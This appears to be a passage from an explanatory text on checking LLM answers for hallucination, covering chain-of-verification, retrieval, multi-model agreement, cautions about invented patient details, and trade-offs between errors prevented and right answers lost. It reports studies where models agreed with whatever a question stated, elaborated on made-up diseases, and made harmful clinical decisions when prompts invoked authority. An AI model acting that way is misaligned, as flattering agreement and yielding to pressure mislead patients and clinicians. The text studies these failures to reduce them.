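A model can check its answer repeatedly before the reader sees anything. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method, which has four steps, shown here with the paper's example.

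1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York, it lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
2. It writes questions to test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers the questions separately, without seeing the draft. Its answers are Chicago for Clinton, New York for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. It revises the draft to fit these answers, which removes Clinton and Bloomberg.

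The method works because a model can often answer a direct question about something it got wrong in a longer text. In tests of Llama 65B, a 2023 model, only about 17% of the names in its draft lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly.

The separation in the third step matters because a model bases each new word on the text before it. If that text includes the draft, the model may simply copy the draft's mistakes. A test on biographies used FActScore, which measures the share of claims that are supported. The drafts scored 55.9%. The score rose to 60.8% when the model wrote and answered the questions in one go, 63.7% when it answered each question separately, and 71.4% when it also compared each answer with the draft as a separate task.

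The revised biographies averaged 12.3 claims, down from 16.6. Combining these figures suggests that the checking cut unsupported claims from about 7.3 per biography to 3.5, and supported ones only from about 9.3 to 8.8. This works much better than simply shortening an answer, which removes true claims nearly as fast as false ones.

The trade-off was worse for lists of people by profession and birthplace. With the most accurate version of the method, false names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call that loss relatively small, although it is more than a third of the correct names.

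Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, apparently because the model tended to agree with whatever the question stated. Asking "Is methotrexate taken once a day?" gives the model a wrong answer to agree with, which asking "How often do people with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate?" avoids. A patient can do the same check themselves by asking the open question in a new conversation instead of asking "Are you sure?" in the old one.

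Current models make far fewer errors than Llama 65B did, so checking would improve their answers less. It could still remove true claims, and the 2023 results don't show how often that would happen now.

### When the check repeats the error

Self-checking works best on guesses, because they tend to differ from one attempt to the next, as DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday did. But if a model has learned something false, it will give the same wrong answer in the draft and in the check. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that chain-of-verification can confirm such wrong answers if it has no outside information. For example, a model that confuses methotrexate dosing for arthritis with the daily dosing used in some cancer regimens might answer "once a day" both times.

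Retrieval, or looking up documents, supplies that outside information. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites results for MedROAD V2, a medical system required to check its output by searching the web. Its hallucination rate fell from roughly 10% to 3%, but responses took three to five times as long. In the biography test, the self-checking model did better on more familiar facts than PerplexityAI, which searched for sources. It did worse on the rarest facts, which a model is least likely to have learned.

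A search can also fail if the right page is missing or a wrong one ranks first. Gaps in a legal database caused many of the false alarms from AI citation checkers.

Asking a second model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose three models each miss 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss the same one only 0.8% of the time. If they all learned from the same faulty text, they could all miss the same 20%. Real models probably fall in between, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent. The nine image descriptions, for example, might all get the same label wrong.

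Disagreement is more informative. In the cardiology study described earlier, claims that a second AI checker disputed were far more likely to be wrong than claims picked at random. This is a good reason to show physicians when the models behind a traffic light disagree, rather than showing only their average.

### Warning the model about false details

Sometimes the error starts with the user. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 patient cases that each contained one invented detail, such as a blood test, a physical sign or a disease. One was a test called "serum neurostatin", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. The researchers gave the cases to six models and counted how often the answers elaborated on the false detail.

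With ordinary instructions, six chatbots elaborated on made-up medical details 66% of the time on average. One described the nonexistent "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea. The researchers then added a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. The average fell to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%.

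Making the models always choose the most probable next word did not help significantly. This is unsurprising, since the most probable text after a disease's name is a description of the disease.

The caution had a larger effect on a newer model. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, found that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on an invented detail in 65% of runs without a caution and 7.67% with one. GPT-5 therefore did worse than GPT-4o by default, even though it could evidently treat most of the details with suspicion when cautioned.

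These results don't show how often the caution makes a model doubt something real, such as an unusual but genuine blood test. Every case in the main experiment contained an invented detail, so a model that questioned every test and every disease would have scored perfectly. The caution targets false details in the question, and it may do less to stop the model from inventing a guideline itself.

A similar reminder can reduce dangerous choices when a user presses for them. In about ten million runs, *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm* found that a brief safety reminder reduced potentially harmful decisions from 16.6% to 10.1%. The models made harmful decisions most often when a prompt invoked authority or said that someone else would take responsibility. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* that the reminder helped 19 of the 20 models. However,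 the study measured responses to prepared instructions, not harm to patients.

### Errors prevented, right answers lost and time

The next table converts the results to a common form. "Errors prevented" is the percentage fall in wrong advice followed or false claims written, and "right answers lost" is the percentage fall in right advice followed or true claims written. A dash means the results include no figure.

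| Check | Study | Errors prevented | Right answers lost | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Bo and colleagues | 21% | None | Very little |
| Highlighted words | Bo and colleagues | 32% | 21% | Some |
| Withheld answer | Bo and colleagues | 34% | 12% | Most of the three |
| Forcing designs | Buçinca and colleagues | 25% | About 7% | 30 seconds in one design |
| Self-checking, biographies | Dhuliawala and colleagues | About 52% | About 5% | Many extra requests to the model |
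| Self-checking, lists | Dhuliawala and colleagues | 77% | 36% | Many extra requests to the model |
| Compulsory web search | *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* | About 70% | – | Three to five times as long |
| Caution to the model | Omar and colleagues | 33% | – | Almost none |

The traffic light and PaperTrail are not in the table because their results, an overall score and an amount of editing, can't be converted in this way. The rows also come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the checks. It was easy for self-checking to improve on Llama 65B's answers because most of the names the model listed were wrong, whereas the reader prompts had to change what people did.

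How much harm a check does depends heavily on how often the AI is right. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting words reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and of right advice by 14. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, highlighting slightly improves people's decisions overall. But if 1,000 people initially disagree with an AI that is right in 900 of the cases, highlighting would, at the same rates, stop 18 people from accepting a wrong answer and lead 126 to reject a right one.

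That is seven right answers lost for every error prevented. This trade-off could be worthwhile for a question about a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, but not for most questions. The figure of 126 is uncertain, because the fall in acceptance of right advice was not statistically significant. Still, as models improve, prompts that make people doubt every answer will probably lose more right answers for each error prevented, making checks that single out the doubtful claims more valuable.
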